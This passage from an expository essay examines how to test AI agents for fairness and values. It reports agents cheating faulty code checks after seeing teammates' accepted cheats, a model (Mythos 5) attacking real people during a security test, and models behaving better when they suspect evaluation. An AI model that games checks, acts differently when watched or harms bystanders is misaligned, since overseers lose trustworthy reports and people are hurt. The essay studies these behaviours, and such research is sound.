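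Andric avoided this mistake by averaging each model's answers before comparing the models, which left 24 data points instead of more than a thousand choices. Even these 24 are not fully independent, because seven of the models came from OpenAI, and related models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were probably trained on much of the same material.

### Alone and in a team

Developers mostly want to know whether a model's behaviour in a test predicts its behaviour at work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that testing an agent alone can be badly misleading. In the study, coding agents worked on programming problems in which one of the automatic checks was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the check, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the check.

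When OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, it cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

Agents may have taken the accepted cheat as permission. Telling agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68, even without a teammate's example. Agents that saw the cheat also saw how to get past the check. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat in the record, 59 of 172 agents that saw one cheated.

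If permission is the explanation, the agents may still think that rules matter but have changed their minds about what their employer wanted. A person who sees colleagues openly ignore a rule might likewise conclude that nobody expects it to be followed. Conduct can change because beliefs change, so a change in conduct doesn't prove that the agent had no stable value.

The effect sometimes carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, so most of the influence disappeared. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread during the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

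Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty check in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A test of the model on its own would have predicted its conduct in a team. Vaid warns against generalising to other Claude models, citing a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid's method would suit a dictator game, although Vaid did not study sharing. Some copies of an agent would divide a budget after reading a log in which other agents had kept everything and their manager had approved. Other copies would see a log of equal splits or an empty log. If a model gave half when the log was empty and almost nothing after reading about selfish colleagues, its behaviour when tested alone would poorly predict its behaviour in a company full of agents.

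Asking an agent about its values doesn't solve the problem. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were only simulated.

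### When the model suspects a test

Mythos 5 mistakenly treated real people as part of a test. A model can also behave better because it thinks it is being tested, and this suspicion is now common. In 96 per cent of runs in one test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure does not measure how often the model was convinced it was being tested or acted on the suspicion.

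A model may also distinguish tests from ordinary use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the classifiers could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier scoring just above 0.7 still makes many errors, and it might be detecting some other difference in style between the prompts.

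For fairness tests, it matters most whether a model's awareness of being tested changes what it does. The most direct way to find out is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one sentence about a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's shortcut rate from 34 to 7 per cent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

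*Value Leakage* (2026) reports a similar effect in a task where models' own values bias their answers. Announcing an evaluation reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. In a talk published by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes editing a model's written reasoning. Removing its remarks about being tested increased covert misbehaviour, and inserting such remarks reduced it.

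In all three cases, awareness of a test improved behaviour, so fairness tests may be overestimating how fairly models behave elsewhere, though nobody can yet say by how much. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's audit linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But the company offered little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

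A researcher could add the same kind of announcement to a dictator game. If an agent gave half in 60 per cent of ordinary runs and 90 per cent of announced ones, the announcement would have raised the rate by 30 percentage points. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret. If the model already confidently classed 96 per cent of ordinary runs as tests, the announcement could add information in only 4 per cent, and so could raise the rate of equal splits by at most four points. To learn more, the researcher would need runs that the model classes as real, or records of how agents have divided time and money among actual users.

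### Agents with a known motive

When chimpanzees fail a fairness test, either they lack the motive or the test can't detect it. Researchers can separate the two by building the motive into artificial agents. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues adapted the Fehr–Schmidt formula for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a reward. Their agents lost reward whenever another agent had recently earned more or less than they had. Such agents are small neural networks that learn to play a particular game without human text to imitate.

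Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, compared these inequity-averse agents with a design of their own that combines altruism and fairness. For positive rewards, its utility with two players is:

U = (w × own^r + (1 − w) × other^r)^(1/r)

The weight w is how much the agent cares about its own reward, and r controls how much it minds inequality. When r is 1, only the weighted average matters, so if w is 0.5, rewards of 8 and 2 are worth 5, the same as rewards of 5 and 5. When r is 0.5, the unequal pair is worth only 4.5, while the equal pair is worth 5.

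Pairs of agents learned two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent keeps a river clean, which earns the cleaner nothing. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. The table gives results for the harder version of Cleanup, in which attempts to clean fail half the time. Equality runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when both get the same.

| What the agents' training rewarded | Cleanup: runs in which both cleaned | Harvest: equality | Harvest: joint reward per step |
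|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| The group's average reward | 0 of 10 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Own reward, with penalties for inequality | 2 of 10 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 of 10 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The selfish agents in Harvest were the fairest if fairness is judged by how equal the rewards were, but they had used up the apples and ended with nearly equal shares of a poor harvest. Wei and colleagues suggest that equality is easy to achieve in this game. The Harvest results come from a single random starting point, so the small differences between the scores may be due to chance.

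Checking whether both agents clean the river is a better test. It never classified selfish agents as fair, and it identified the agents with the combined motive nine times in ten. But it missed the inequity-averse agents in eight of ten runs, perhaps because it failed to detect their aversion to inequality or because they never acquired one. Rewarding a motive during training doesn't guarantee that the finished agent has it, and developers who try to train fairness into a language model face the same problem.

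An easy first check with language models is to assign a motive in the prompt. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, told three models to write either collective or selfish strategies for group games, using words such as "altruistic" and "opportunistic". The models then turned the strategies into 9,216 short programs. The researchers ran each program against every possible history of play in a seven-round game to profile its behaviour, then measured how far apart the collective and selfish profiles were.

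The gap between agents given opposite instructions was smallest for Gemini in all three games. For Claude and Gemini, it was much smaller in a game about sharing a natural resource than in the other two. An assigned motive is therefore easier to see in some games than in others. A test should at least separate agents with opposite instructions, but success may show only that the agents obey them.

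A harder check would be to train the motive into the model, as Buchanan and Foster did with attitudes to risk. Suppose three copies of a model were trained to have a beta (the penalty for being ahead) of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Only the third should share in the ordinary dictator game, but the second should share too if each dollar given away became three. Someone who didn't know which copy was which could try to identify each one from its choices in several games.

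### Four views of what the choices reveal

Suppose a model passes most of these checks. People still disagree about whether its choices would reveal values, and whose values they would be.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, defends the view that consistent choices reveal a utility function, a set of numbers that ranks outcomes from worst to best. The study had models choose between many pairs of described outcomes, and found that a utility function fitted the choices better as models got larger. The best argument for this view is that such consistency needs an explanation. A model that prefers A to B and B to C need not prefer A to C. If its preferences are consistent in this way across a wide range of outcomes, and the fitted numbers predict choices it has not yet made, something in the model seems to be ranking outcomes. Economists attribute preferences to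 people on much the same evidence.

However, a model that predicted the answers of one imaginary person would be just as consistent without wanting any of the outcomes. A model also gives up nothing by choosing between two descriptions, and a forced choice can make indifference look like preference. Andric's models had to favour someone only after the balanced option was gone. In the fairness games, no single level of inequity aversion fits both what Mistral 7B offered and what it demanded. A defender of the utility function could let it depend on the model's role, the currency and the wording, but with enough of these additions it would fit any behaviour and so could not predict what a model will do.

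Others think measured preferences are too unstable to count as values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argued this in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) about the cultural values that researchers attribute to language models. They found that small changes in how a test presents its questions could greatly change the results, and that a model's views on some issues did not reliably predict its views on others. If a model gives away a different amount when a test says "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin", the choice of abbreviation partly determines whether the researcher finds the model generous.

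This is a strong objection to any conclusion drawn from a single prompt, but it doesn't rule out that models have values. A noisy measurement can still be informative. Suppose one model offers 40 per cent on average across many wordings and another offers 10 per cent, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the variation is random and roughly bell-shaped, the first model will offer more in about 98 per cent of comparisons. Some models are also more stable than others, and Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed their offers. Some changes to the story, unlike a change of abbreviation, are good reasons to share less.

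A third view is that the values belong to a persona. A language model can write as a miser or a saint, so it seems arbitrary to say that either one's preferences are the model's own. On this view, post-training makes the helpful assistant the default character, and a fairness test measures that character. This would explain why a model's offers can change when it acts as an adviser instead of a player. It also gives developers reason to worry that a long conversation or a new system prompt could bring out a character with different values.

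But personas seem to affect what models write about themselves more than what they do. *The Personality Illusion* found that giving a model a personality shifted its self-reports in the intended direction but had small or inconsistent effects on its behaviour. Some dispositions must then persist across characters, and it is reasonable to attribute those to the model. The distinction between model and character also matters less in practice if the default character is stable, because users will mostly deal with that character.

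The most cautious view is that only functional labels are justified, like the "functional" teaching of meerkats. An agent that gives up credits to equalise payoffs would show "functional fairness". Andric uses "overconfidence" this way, to mean a mismatch between two scores, not anything the model believes. Functional labels let researchers describe and compare behaviour without first settling whether AI systems have wants or feelings.

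The label can be too weak, though. Suppose an agent shares in many unfamiliar situations, continues when sharing makes it worse off, and stops when researchers suppress an internal representation of equality. That would be good evidence that the agent has a value in the sense of a stable disposition, which doesn't require feelings. Researchers would then need some further reason not to call it a value.

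A functional label can also be too strong. Calling an agent "inequity-averse", or even "functionally inequity-averse", implies that it will act to reduce inequality in games it hasn't played yet. Both labels would be wrong for an agent that gives half out of habit, even when doing so leaves it far behind.
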